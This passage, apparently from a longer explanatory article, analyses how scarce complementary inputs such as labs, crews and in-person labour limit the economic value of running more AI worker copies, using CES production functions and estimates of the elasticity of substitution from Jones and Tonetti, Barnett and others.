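# How other scarce inputs limit the value of additional AI workers

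## What does it mean to add AI workers, and why might more of them add little?

An AI worker copy is one running instance of an AI system that does work a person could do at a computer, such as writing software, drafting a contract or planning an experiment. A company trains the system once, at great expense, and can then run many instances, each on a different job. Adding a worker requires chip capacity but no schooling or recruitment. Workers produce things together with machines, materials, information and other people, and economists have long recognized that when those stay fixed, each further worker tends to add less than the one before. Some analysts infer that the country with the most AI chips will have the largest workforce, and that the largest workforce will bring economic and strategic advantage. The smaller contribution of each further worker is a reason to doubt the second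 inference, even when the countries being compared run equally good models.

### Copies and the chips that run them

Inference compute, the computing power used to run trained AI systems rather than train them, determines how many copies can work at once. The same chips can often do either job. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, assumes that the computers used to train a powerful model could then run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

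Engineers can now measure how many copies of an AI a machine can run at once. In *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis replayed recorded sessions of coding agents, AI systems that work through a programming job step by step, and raised the number of simultaneous agents until the service became too slow. The most lenient setting required three requests in four to run at 20 tokens (fragments of words) a second or faster; stricter settings required 60 and 180. Adding agents to a machine slows each one down, so the number of copies a given stock of chips can run depends on how fast its owner wants them to be.

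The number of agents a megawatt can support also depends heavily on the kind of chip. Forkast, a trade news site, reports 91,507 agents per megawatt for Nvidia's rack of 72 recent GB300 chips at the lenient setting, roughly 20 times the figure for the older H200. Part of that gap may come from tuning, since Nvidia configured the GB300 system and Artificial Analysis configured the H200. The megawatt also covers only the processors and their memory, so a whole data centre, which must also power cooling and networking, would run fewer agents per megawatt. Still, the direction agrees with Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a research organisation's collection of hardware data, which shows that worldwide capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Agents also depend on memory and the links between chips, which raw computing power doesn't measure.

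### Heim's claim

The policy researcher Lennart Heim made the best-known argument for the larger AI workforce in spring 2025, first in ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* and then in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*. He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year but thought this mattered less than people feared, because a manufacturer with few production lines can still build one flagship product but cannot supply a market. Heim described AI systems as "virtual employees" whose number depends directly on compute. He argued that with roughly ten times China's compute, the United States could deploy proportionally more of them in drug discovery, logistics, industrial robotics and AI research, and that the advantage would compound over time.

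Heim's argument has two steps. The first, that more compute runs more copies, is close to a matter of engineering, with the qualifications above. The second, that more copies bring a broad economic advantage, is a claim about what the copies are worth, and Heim supports it with the factory comparison rather than an estimate. He never says that ten times the workers would produce ten times the output. His own examples would make that hard to defend, because drug discovery, logistics and robotics all need laboratories, vehicles or machines that do not multiply with the number of copies.

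The ratio is less certain than "ten times" suggests. A chart in the same commentary gives the United States 77% of compute and China 12%, nearer six to one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), from the same month, gives 75% and 15% for the large machines in its dataset. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That is about seven to one, and the gap is widening. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news story on the Epoch AI release, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. The story also reports that China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but that its chips are weaker on average.

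Other ways of counting give larger ratios. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Chinese companies owned just over 5%, a ratio of about fourteen to one. That count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and neither amount is trivial. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates, using illustrative figures, that rented foreign machines supply about a fifth of China's compute. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a ratio of roughly sixteen to one. How much the disagreement matters depends on the second step of Heim's argument. If extra copies lose value quickly, a fourteen-to-one advantage is worth little more than a seven-to-one advantage.

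The value of additional AI workers also depends on what else each country has. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues for keeping American export controls on chips and stresses that the American lead rests on computing power alone. He writes that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation.

### Architects and a building crew

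Suppose a building firm has one crew, which can build ten houses a year, and each architect it hires can draw plans for four. With one architect, the firm finishes four houses and the crew is idle for more than half the year. A second architect raises the total to eight. A third draws four more plans, but the crew has time to build only two of them, so a fourth architect adds no houses.

The marginal value of an architect is what one more adds when everything else stays the same. In this example, the first two architects add four houses each, the third adds two, and the fourth adds none. With four architects, the firm builds an average of two and a half houses per architect, and an owner who looked only at that average might hire a fifth, who would add no houses. Architects and builders are complements, which means that each makes the other more valuable and a shortage of one makes the other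 less valuable. While the firm has one or two architects, plans are the bottleneck, the scarce complement that currently limits output. From the third architect onwards, the crew is the bottleneck, and the firm needs another crew to build more houses.

Few real firms are this rigid. An idle fourth architect could design a simpler house, and if that saved the crew a tenth of its time, the firm would build eleven houses instead of ten. The firm could also buy finished wall panels from a factory to replace some of the crew's work. Economists call inputs that can replace each other substitutes, and they measure how easily one replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, the scarce input caps output no matter how much of the other input the firm adds, but there is no such cap when σ is above 1. The rigid firm in the example has a σ of zero, and a simple formula shows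 how fast marginal value falls in less extreme cases.

A firm with ten times the architects and ten times the crews builds ten times the houses. Heim's "proportionally" is therefore roughly right about how many copies a country can run, but it would apply to output only if the other inputs, like the crews in this example, multiplied too.

### The Baumol effect and the O-ring

Two older economic ideas come up constantly in this debate, and writers on AI tend to run them together.

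The Baumol effect, which the economist William Baumol set out in 1967, concerns where labour and money go when some activities become more productive and others do not. His standard example of an activity that stays equally productive was the live string quartet, which needs as many players and minutes as ever. Coey (2025) reduces the effect to an economy with two products, houses and computer code, which people want in equal amounts. Programmers become steadily more productive, while builders do not. If the economy has 100 workers, 50 initially build and 50 program, making 50 units of each product. Once programmers are ten times as productive, nine of them can match the output of 91 builders, so most programmers become builders and output rises to about 91 units of each. When programmers are a hundred times as productive, output reaches 99, but it can never exceed 100 because 100 workers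 can build at most 100 houses.

Code becomes so cheap that its share of spending shrinks towards zero. Statisticians weight each sector's growth by its share of spending, so total growth slows even as programmers keep improving.

Coey warns against reading too much into this, because near-zero growth can follow an enormous gain, and people would keep the gain. The warning is fair, although it depends on σ. In the strict version above, living standards can only double, but if people can partly replace houses with things that code provides, the total gain before growth fades may be many times larger. Substitutes also appear over time. Baumol granted that recordings and broadcasts had become close replacements for the live quartet.

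In Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, a product requires many tasks, each task preserves some fraction of the product's full value, and the fractions multiply. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, even though the shuttle's other parts worked. If ten tasks each preserve 90% of the value, the product keeps only about 35% of it (0.9 to the tenth power). Suppose AI workers now perform nine of the tasks perfectly and a person still performs the tenth at 90%. The product then keeps 90% of its value, which is a large improvement, but adding more AI workers can't raise that figure. If the person performed the tenth task at 50%, the product would keep only 50%. Kremer also assumed that numbers don't make up for quality within a task, so two careless workers can't replace one careful one. An essential task of this kind is called a weak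 link.

The practical difference is whether workers can move between tasks. Output in Coey's economy nearly doubles because programmers can become builders, which is the movement the Baumol effect describes. In Kremer's model, moving people from the other nine tasks to the weak tenth one helps only if some of them are good at it. An AI copy that runs out of useful desk work cannot switch to manual work, but a person whose desk work it has taken over can, so some of the value of an extra copy may depend on how readily people retrain.

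### What limits the returns to intelligence

Amodei illustrated the same problem with an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it has run out of planes, more pilots do not help much. He proposed talking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" and asking which other factors become limiting when intelligence is very high, a framing that AI researchers took up.

Amodei listed five limiting factors and called the list a guess. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments must run in sequence because each builds on the last. The second is the need for data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them. The third is intrinsic complexity, since even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than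 people can now. The fourth is constraints from humans, including laws, clinical-trial requirements, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks such constraints have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. The fifth is physical laws, such as the minimum energy a computer must use to erase a bit of information.

He still believes that the rate of major discoveries in biology, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, could rise tenfold or more if there were many more talented, creative researchers. But most of his reasons support having better researchers rather than more of them. He points out that a small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and takes this as a sign of skill. He adds that scientists knew of CRISPR in bacteria for some 25 years before anyone realised it could be used for gene editing. Only his remark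 that many discoveries are independent, so researchers can pursue them at the same time, directly supports having a larger number of equally able copies.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, turned Amodei's question into a model. He treats research as a set of complementary tasks, some done by machines and others by people. In his model, making machines better at tasks they already do brings diminishing returns, but increasing the share of tasks they can do raises the returns again.

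### Number, worth and delay

Some shortages limit how many AI workers can run, while others limit how much each one is worth. A shortage of chips, memory or data-centre power reduces the number of copies, which tends to make each extra copy worth more. A shortage of inputs that complement AI work, such as laboratories or building crews, makes each extra copy worth less. Electricity shortages can have either effect, because a shortage at a data centre reduces the number of copies, while one at a factory leaves the copies that design its products with less to do.

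Additional workers may also seem to add little because their benefit is delayed. If a house takes a year to finish, a new architect adds nothing visible until then, and the owner might wrongly conclude that hiring her was a mistake. Similarly, a five-year clinical trial postpones the benefit of a new drug without making the drug less useful. But if a hospital system has room for only twenty trials a year, that limit reduces the value of the twenty-first drug candidate for as long as capacity stays fixed. Amodei expects many such limits to soften into delays in the long run, for instance if AI workers develop laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. The length of a delay still matters to anyone in a contest, since a government that wants an advantage within three years gains little from a drug that reaches patients in eight.

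## How fast does the value of an extra copy fall in a simple model?

The building firm, with its σ of zero, is an extreme case. For less extreme cases, economists calculate what an extra worker adds using a formula called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. "Constant" means that σ stays the same however many workers there are.

### From two inputs to one output

Let n be the number of copies and x the quantity of everything that complements them, such as machines, materials and people's decisions. Both are measured relative to their starting levels, so they start at 1, as does output, Y. If copies could do all the work of the complements, output would be a weighted sum, Y = s·n + (1−s)·x, where s is the weight on copies. With s = 1/3, each increase of 1 in n would add a third of the starting output. In the rigid case, where neither input can replace the other,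 output equals the smaller of n and x, so increasing n alone from 1 adds nothing.

The CES formula covers both extremes and everything between them. It raises each input to a power, takes the weighted average, and then reverses the power:

Y = [s·n^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s)·x^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

It is easier to read with p written for the power (σ−1)/σ:

Y = [s·n^p + (1−s)·x^p]^(1/p)

When σ is very large, p is close to 1 and the formula approaches the weighted sum. When σ is 0.5, p is −1. As σ falls towards zero, p becomes more negative and the average depends mostly on the smaller input. At σ = 1 the power is zero and the formula is undefined, but as σ approaches 1 from either side, the result approaches Y = n^s·x^(1−s), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function.

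σ also describes how firms respond to prices. If the work of copies becomes 1% cheaper relative to the complements, firms use about σ% more of it per unit of complements, so half a percent more at σ = 0.5 and 2% more at σ = 2. Doubling both inputs always doubles output. Any fall in the value of extra copies therefore comes from the shortage of complements, and an economy doesn't suffer from it merely by being large.

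### The marginal value of a copy

To find what one more copy adds, take the formula without its outer power, Y^p = s·n^p + (1−s)·x^p, and differentiate both sides with respect to n while x stays fixed. The result is p·Y^(p−1)·(dY/dn) = p·s·n^(p−1). The two p's cancel, and because 1−p equals 1/σ, the rest rearranges to

marginal value = s·(Y/n)^(1/σ)

Y/n is the average output per copy. It starts at 1, so the marginal value starts at s. If competition pushes the pay for a copy's work to its marginal value, s is also the share of output initially paid for copies' work.

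The marginal value of a copy is proportional to the average output per copy raised to the power 1/σ. Suppose σ is 0.5, so the exponent is 2, and the number of copies rises tenfold. Output rises to 1.43 times its original level, so the average per copy falls to a seventh of what it was. The marginal value falls to a seventh squared, or about 2%, of what it was. Using the fall in the average to estimate the value of the next copy would overestimate it sevenfold.

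The table applies both formulas with s = 1/3 and x = 1. It shows output as a multiple of its initial level and marginal value as a percentage of its initial level.

| σ | Output, 10 times the copies | Marginal value | Output, 100 times the copies | Marginal value | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | about 0.1% | 1.19 | under 0.0001% | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 2% | 1.49 | 0.02% | 1.50 |
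| 1 | 2.15 | 22% | 4.64 | 5% | none |
| 2 | 2.96 | 54% | 16 | 40% | none |

The marginal value of a copy falls in every row, including the last, where copies replace the complements fairly easily. But at σ = 2 it never drops below a third of its initial level, so a country could keep gaining output by adding copies. At σ = 0.5, going from ten to a hundred times the initial number of copies raises output by less than 5%.

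*Comment on Barnett 2025* describes an estimate in which a thousandfold increase in the remote workforce, which can do about 34% of tasks, multiplies output by 300 at σ = 10 but by only 1.5 to 3 at σ = 0.5. The same CES formula gives similar results, about 303 and 1.5.

Falling marginal value also changes who gets the money. In the σ = 0.5 row, with ten times as many copies, each earns 2% of the original rate, so together they earn about a fifth of what the original number earned, although output is 43% higher. The owners of the complements earn about twice as much as before. Charles Jones of Stanford (not the Northwestern economist who modelled research tasks) attributes high returns to this kind of scarcity in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), his slides for a talk in May. At σ = 2, the copies' combined earnings would rise more than fivefold. The value of σ therefore matters to a country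 that has many copies but must buy the complements from someone else.

### Why the curve flattens so early

At σ = 0.5, the formula matches the arithmetic of a job done in two stages that can't overlap. Suppose the job takes one hour of desk work and then two hours in a workshop. Ten copies sharing the desk work finish it in six minutes, so the job takes two hours and six minutes instead of three hours, and the firm completes 1.43 times as many jobs. With a hundred copies, the desk work takes 36 seconds. The second copy saves half an hour, but all the copies after the tenth can save only six minutes between them, because the workshop stage still takes two hours.

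The curve flattens early because the copies can only shorten the part of the job that they do, and the first few shorten it most. At σ = 0.3 the curve flattens even sooner, and doubling the copies achieves three-quarters of the gain that an unlimited number would bring. When σ is above 1, the copies can also take over some of the workshop's job, for instance by redesigning the product to need less machining, so there is always something left for them to shorten.

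In an essay with the same title as his slides, Jones gives an everyday example. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but someone must still decide which matrix to invert. Output did not rise in proportion to computing power, but this is also true in the σ = 2 row, where output has no ceiling, so the comparison alone doesn't establish that a ceiling exists.

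### The ceiling

When σ is below 1, p is negative, and n^p shrinks towards zero as n grows. The copies' term disappears from the formula and only the complements' term remains. With x = 1, output approaches

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

and never reaches it. With s = 1/3 and σ = 0.5, this is 1.5, the ratio of the three-hour job to the two-hour job.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive the same ceiling in a more detailed model. Production in their model requires many complementary tasks, each of which can be done by either people or machines. They divide the tasks into two groups, give machines unlimited productivity in the first, and leave the second unchanged. Unlimited productivity has the same effect in this model as an unlimited number of equally able copies, because the formula depends only on how much work gets done.

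Their first example is software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP. If AI did everything that software now does, with unlimited productivity, GDP would rise by about 2% at σ = 0.5, and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use as their baseline. When a task's share of GDP, s, is small, the gain is approximately s·σ/(1−σ), which equals s only if σ is 0.5. In his slides, Jones omits this condition and says that an infinite amount of any task raises GDP by that task's share. The error is small in absolute terms for software, but for larger shares the rule fails even at σ = 0.5, where a task that makes up a third of GDP yields a gain of 50%.

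The second example is all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, which makes s one third, as in the table. If productivity in all cognitive work became unlimited, GDP would rise by only 19% at σ = 0.3, according to the formula (they print 18%). This small gain depends heavily on σ. In their chart, the ceiling is 1.14 times current GDP at σ = 0.25, 1.5 times at σ = 0.5 and 3.38 times at σ = 0.75.

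The March 2026 version is preliminary, and its numbers have probably changed since. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critique published in July, cites a σ of 0.2 from the paper, which would lower the gain from cognitive work to about 11%. A figure of 19% also circulates with a different meaning, from another of Jones's calculations. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, reports from Jones's article in that journal that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced half of all economic inputs. That result fits the ceiling formula with s = 1/2 and σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.3, replacing half would raise GDP by 35%.

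A σ slightly below 1 puts a ceiling on output, but the ceiling is too high to matter much in practice. At σ = 0.9 and s = 1/3, it is about 38 times the starting output. Ten times the copies would raise output to 2.02 times its starting level, compared with 2.15 at σ = 1, a difference too small to detect in the data. The case for small returns therefore depends on σ being well below 1, such as 0.5 or less. Whether σ is that low in real economies is an empirical question, and estimates vary with what economists count as the two inputs.

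The share s matters as much. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 1.5 when copies do a third of the work, 2 when they do half, and 10 when they do nine tenths. Jones writes that making 17 of a chain's 20 links infinitely strong "can have modest effects". If the links have equal shares, output would rise to about 2.3 times its original level with σ = 0.3 and 6.7 times with σ = 0.5. Most people would consider those gains large. Better AI or robots can raise s by extending the range of automated tasks, but more copies of the same AI don't change it.

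### What the model leaves out

The calculation's results are pessimistic mostly because it keeps x at 1. The ceiling is proportional to x, so doubling the complements doubles it. Once copies are plentiful, even a small increase in complements matters a lot. At σ = 0.5, an economy that already has ten times the copies gains slightly more from 5% more complements than from another tenfold increase in copies. AI workers might help produce those complements, and part of their value would then come from raising the ceiling.

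The calculation also leaves out the people whose work the copies take over. Jones and Tonetti keep the other tasks unchanged, but many displaced office workers would look for other jobs. Suppose all of them moved into the remaining human work and were as good at it as the people already there. In the cognitive-work example, the labour available for those tasks would double. Extending the formula to three inputs with equal shares (copies, the remaining human work, and existing machines) then gives a ceiling of about 1.48 instead of 1.19 at σ = 0.3, and 2 instead of 1.5 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.3, the people who moved would account for more than half of the total gain. This is the most favourable assumption, since an accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician, but a ceiling that leaves all displaced workers idle is too low.

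New products are harder to fit into the model. With a fixed list of tasks, copies can only do more of what the economy already does, and nobody can invent a product that needs a great deal of thinking and very little else. Jones and Tonetti defend the fixed list by arguing that when all tasks are essential, an additional task is one more thing that can hold production back. They treat inventions as new ways to do old tasks, so a satellite-guided tractor is a new way to till the soil. They also tried a version with new kinds of goods, and report that it complicated the model while leading to many of the same predictions. This is more reassuring about their growth forecasts than about the ceiling, because consumers who can shift their spending towards thinking-heavy products are in effect replacing one input with another, and a σ estimated from today's products would not reflect this substitution.

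Finally, σ itself can change. In Jones and Tonetti's model, it measures how easily tasks substitute for one another while the division of tasks between people and machines stays fixed. Once firms can also automate more tasks, capital replaces labour more easily than σ implies. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, finds a more abrupt version of this result using one CES function nested inside another. While machines can do only some steps of a complex task, they increase the demand for people in the remaining steps, and scarce human work limits growth. That bottleneck disappears when machines can do every step, so a σ measured before then would be a poor guide to substitution afterwards.

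For this reason the ceiling isn't a forecast, and Jones and Tonetti present it as a warm-up for a model in which machines gradually take over more tasks. In that model growth can eventually explode, though slowly, if no task permanently requires people. Bayesian Investor argues that even this is too slow. Bayesian Investor predicts robots that can do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around the end of the decade, and holds that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The prediction rests mainly on extending the rapid progress in computer-based tasks to physical ones, which is a large step. Even if it proves right, the conclusion about elasticity applies only to human labour, not to other scarce inputs. Bayesian Investor also expects limits resembling energy shortages after 2030, and the value of another copy would then depend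 on how easily its work can replace energy.

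## What does economic evidence say about how replaceable the other inputs are?

Economists have no direct estimate of σ between AI worker copies and everything else, because AI agents haven't done paid work for long enough to show up in national statistics. They borrow estimates for other pairs of inputs, and the result depends heavily on which pair they choose. For machines and workers, most estimates lie between 0.3 and 0.7, a range in which extra copies lose value quickly. For graduates and non-graduates, most lie above 1, and one attempt to estimate σ between remote and in-person work produced a value of nearly 13.

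An AI copy may fully replace an accountant without being able to lay bricks. The σ that sets a ceiling on output measures how easily more accounting can make up for less bricklaying. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, use the example of a dance video, which needs both dancing and computer code. Even if software takes over all the coding, the producer still has to pay the dancers. Jones and Tonetti also distinguish between replacing a person within a task and replacing one task with another. Some models treat AI and labour as perfect substitutes across the whole economy, but according to *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), this assumption requires an elasticity far above existing estimates.

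### Machines and workers

Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 on the literature about capital and labour. Gechert and colleagues (2022) survey that literature and argue for an average of 0.3, while Oberfield and Raval (2021) find 0.5 to 0.7 and Young (2025) finds 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti chose the bottom of this range because firms can also automate more tasks, which makes estimates for capital and labour upper bounds on σ between tasks.

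These studies mostly concern traditional capital, as *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) notes of Oberfield and Raval's, and evidence on equipment such as forklifts may not apply to software that drafts contracts. Bontadini and colleagues provide more relevant evidence in a preliminary draft from April 2026. They estimated how each input's share of costs changed when relative prices changed, using data on nine industries in twelve countries over 1998–2007 and 2011–2019. They find a σ of 0.54 between capital and labour, and 0.39 between software and all other inputs. When they split capital into three kinds, every pair of inputs had an elasticity below 1, with estimates from 0.38 to 0.89.

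When σ is below 1 and an input becomes cheaper, firms buy more of it, but its share of spending still falls. Jones and Tonetti find this pattern in computers, whose share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, despite the enormous growth in computing power.

The decline is surprisingly small, though. If computing power had grown a hundredfold relative to output since 2000, with a fixed list of uses and a σ of 0.3, the computers' share would have fallen from 4.3% to less than 0.0001% under the CES formula. Under the same assumptions about growth and uses, the fall to 3.0% fits a σ of about 0.93, at which unlimited cognitive work could raise output to more than 200 times its starting level. Jones and Tonetti can reconcile the slow decline with a much lower σ because computers also took over new tasks, which pushed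 their share back up. We can't determine from the share alone which explanation is right.

The official capital figures also miss some computing, because firms that rent cloud services record them as a running cost. Bontadini and colleagues warn that this biases estimates of σ downwards. They also report that the share of American income going to software and related research has risen sharply since 2017, mostly within the software industry. They left that industry out of their estimates because substitution might work differently there, so their estimates provide little evidence about the industry where AI agents are probably most useful.

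### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti use their σ to estimate how much automation contributed to past growth in total factor productivity, the output that a given combination of labour and capital produces. Total factor productivity in American private business grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023.

To estimate when tasks were automated, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector, all of which people could in principle do, and to judge how far machines had taken over each one by a given year. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over roughly 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate tasks with high labour costs first. They find this natural because tasks that are hard for people, such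 as long calculations, are often easy for machines.

When machines take over a task, the same number of workers can concentrate on fewer tasks, so output per worker rises even if nobody gets better at anything. After subtracting this effect, Jones and Tonetti find that improvements in people's own performance and all other sources of progress together contributed at most −0.1% a year. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

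Jones and Tonetti then imagine that automation had stopped in 1950. Machines keep improving at their historical pace, but only at the tasks they already did. Capital's share of income then falls almost to zero instead of reaching 42%, because better machines on a fixed list of tasks matter less and less. Productivity growth loses at least 1.0 of its 1.2 points, or 87%. The losses are smaller in single industries, at 57% in motor vehicles, 50% in retail and 20% in computers, partly because the scenario could stop automation in most of them only from 1987.

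The frozen economy is the nearest historical parallel to adding copies of an AI whose abilities stay the same. More copies, like better machines, get more work done on a fixed set of tasks, but past growth depended largely on widening that set. The calculation assumes a low σ, so its result isn't independent evidence that σ is low. The lost share of growth is 57% at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5, where a loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen.

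At σ = 0.5, the accounting implies that people and all other sources of progress got worse by at least 0.9% a year. At σ = 0.7, the same formula gives a decline of about 3% a year for seven decades, which is hard to believe. That supports a low σ only if ChatGPT dated automation correctly. When Jones and Tonetti halve its automation rate, the minimum lead of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, so freezing automation might not have reduced growth much.

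Jones and Tonetti called ChatGPT's estimates the key "weak link" of their January 2026 draft, which reported that freezing automation would have eliminated "essentially all" productivity growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributes "around half" of past economic growth to automation. That may be compatible with the 87%. American income per person has grown 2% a year since 1870, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), and 1.0 point is about half of that. Bayesian Investor adds that the data series end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

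### Barnett's case for easy substitution

Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 newsletter for Epoch AI that σ between remote and in-person work is probably well above 1. He first had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and found that people could do 34% of them remotely. Dingel and Neiman had earlier found that people could do 37% of jobs entirely from home. In Barnett's data, the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations, so most jobs mix the two kinds of work.

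Barnett's main evidence on σ is the Covid-19 pandemic. Roughly a third of American workers began working from home, yet GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Barnett attributes much of that fall to people who stopped working altogether. He reasons that output should have fallen much further if remote tasks were poor replacements for in-person tasks. He also fitted a CES function to American data since 2008 and obtained a σ of 12.9, which he says readers should take with "a huge grain of salt".

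Barnett also used skilled and unskilled labour as a stand-in for remote and in-person work. A survey of 682 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between them, from 72 studies, found that most were between 1 and 3. It also found that journals had favoured low estimates, so the true value might be nearer 4. For a pessimistic case, Barnett used 0.5, the value some economists assume for food and other goods, because goods such as refrigerators can't replace food for a starving person.

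He then multiplied the remote workforce by 100 to 1,000 and assumed that half of the displaced workers would move to in-person tasks. Output about doubles at σ = 0.5 and rises more than tenfold at σ = 10, the case he considers more likely. On his rough assumptions, running ten billion such workers continuously would take about 250 million Nvidia H100 chips.

The pandemic evidence is weaker than it looks. *Comment on Barnett 2025*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two reasons to think Barnett's estimate of 12.9 is too high. The tasks that moved online were probably the easiest to do remotely, so we can't infer much from them about surgery or cleaning. The estimate also doesn't account for the enormous government stimulus that supported output while people were changing how they worked.

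A more basic problem is that the pandemic tested whether people could do the same tasks somewhere else, while σ measures how well more of some tasks can make up for fewer of others. An accountant who moves from an office to her kitchen still does accounting. Barnett allows for a version of this problem, in which output held up because many "in-person" jobs could have been done remotely all along, but he argues that a larger remote share would also make automation very valuable. At σ = 0.5, however, even a remote share of 60% would cap output at 2.5 times its current level, which is a large gain but not a tenfold one.

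Evidence on skilled labour avoids the problem of location, but graduates can also take jobs that don't need a degree. Some of the measured substitution between graduates and non-graduates probably reflects this flexibility, which an AI copy without a body doesn't have.

The reply also disputes the cautious case. The 0.5 for food comes from a paper on inflation policy in developing countries, and that paper's values of 0.34 to 0.6 appear to rest on intuition. Studies of production often find much lower figures. Atalay (2017), for instance, estimated a σ close to zero between the materials and services that American industries buy from one another. However, the reply notes that remote-capable jobs pay above-average wages, so 34% is probably too low a share. The jobs that Dingel and Neiman classify as doable from home earn 46% of wages. Using that share at σ = 0.5 would raise the ceiling from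 1.5 to 1.85 times current output.

### Accountants and bricklayers

Even if σ is 10 today, it might not stay there. The reply shows this with an economy of two firms, one of accountants and one of bricklayers, that each use both remote and in-person work. A simplified version with round numbers is easier to follow.

Suppose the economy has 34 hours of desk work and 66 hours of hands-on work available. An accounting contract takes three hours of desk work and one hour of hands-on work, such as counting a client's stock. A bricklaying contract takes one hour of desk work and three hours of hands-on work. Firms can't change these proportions, but customers don't mind which kind of contract they get. The economy can complete 4.5 accounting contracts and 20.5 bricklaying contracts, or 25 in total.

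AI copies now supply more desk hours. With eight extra desk hours, the economy can give up one bricklaying contract and use the three on-site hours it frees to complete three more accounting contracts, a net gain of two. Each further eight hours brings the same gain until desk hours reach 198, nearly six times their original number. The economy then completes 66 contracts, 2.64 times as many as before. Further copies add nothing, because every on-site hour is already going into accounting. An economist who had only watched desk work double, or even quintuple, would have seen no fall in the value of an extra hour and might have concluded that desk work could replace on-site work without limit.

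All the substitution in this example comes from customers switching between products, because no firm replaces hands-on work with desk work. The substitution ends when customers have nothing left to switch away from. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) also derives economy-wide substitution from firms that use inputs in fixed proportions, an idea it traces to Houthakker in 1955.

The reply's model is less rigid. Its economy-wide σ is a weighted average of how easily customers switch between products and how easily each firm switches between inputs. As desk work becomes cheaper, both firms spend more of their budgets on hands-on work, so further cuts in the price of desk work benefit customers less. The average then gives more weight to the firms' limited ability to switch inputs. In one calibration, σ is 44 between the products and 0.01 within each firm. The economy-wide σ starts at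 about 10 and later falls below 1, and output stops growing at about 2.3 times its original level.

These values illustrate a possibility rather than describe a real economy. A σ of 44 between products is far above anything the reply cites from the literature. An influential model it mentions, from Baqaee and Farhi (2019), uses 0.9 for consumers choosing between industries, 0.5 between a firm's own labour and capital and the inputs it buys, and 0.001 among those purchased inputs. With a consumer value of 0.9 and inflexible firms, the economy-wide σ would start below 1 rather than fall from a high value, and Barnett's estimate would be wrong about the present.

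The cap also depends on how much hands-on work the accounting firm needs. When the reply assumes that accounting is 99% remote, output rises about fiftyfold, even though the firms are just as inflexible. Barnett's larger figures therefore require an attractive product that takes almost no hands-on work to make, and customers who will accept a lot of it in place of other things.

### Where the displaced workers go

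Copies that replace office workers also free people for in-person jobs. According to the reply, this is vital if bottlenecks arise quickly, because the ceiling in both the two-firm model and the CES model rises in proportion to the amount of in-person work.

Suppose that remote tasks occupy 34% of workers and that those who move to in-person work are as good at it as the people already there. If half of these workers move, the in-person workforce grows by about 26%, and if all move, by about 52%. The table shows the resulting output, as a multiple of its starting level, when the number of remote workers rises a thousandfold.

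| Displaced workers who move | CES model, σ = 0.5 | Two-firm model, capped at 2.3 | CES model, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.3 | about 300 |
| Half | 1.9 | 2.9 | about 300 |
| All | 2.3 | 3.5 | about 300 |

At σ = 0.5, nearly half of the gain from Barnett's "doubling" therefore depends on retraining. At σ = 10, retraining makes almost no difference, because copies already do nearly everything the extra people could do. A government that expects copies to run into bottlenecks has more reason to help accountants become electricians than one that shares Barnett's optimism.

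### From small changes to a thousandfold one

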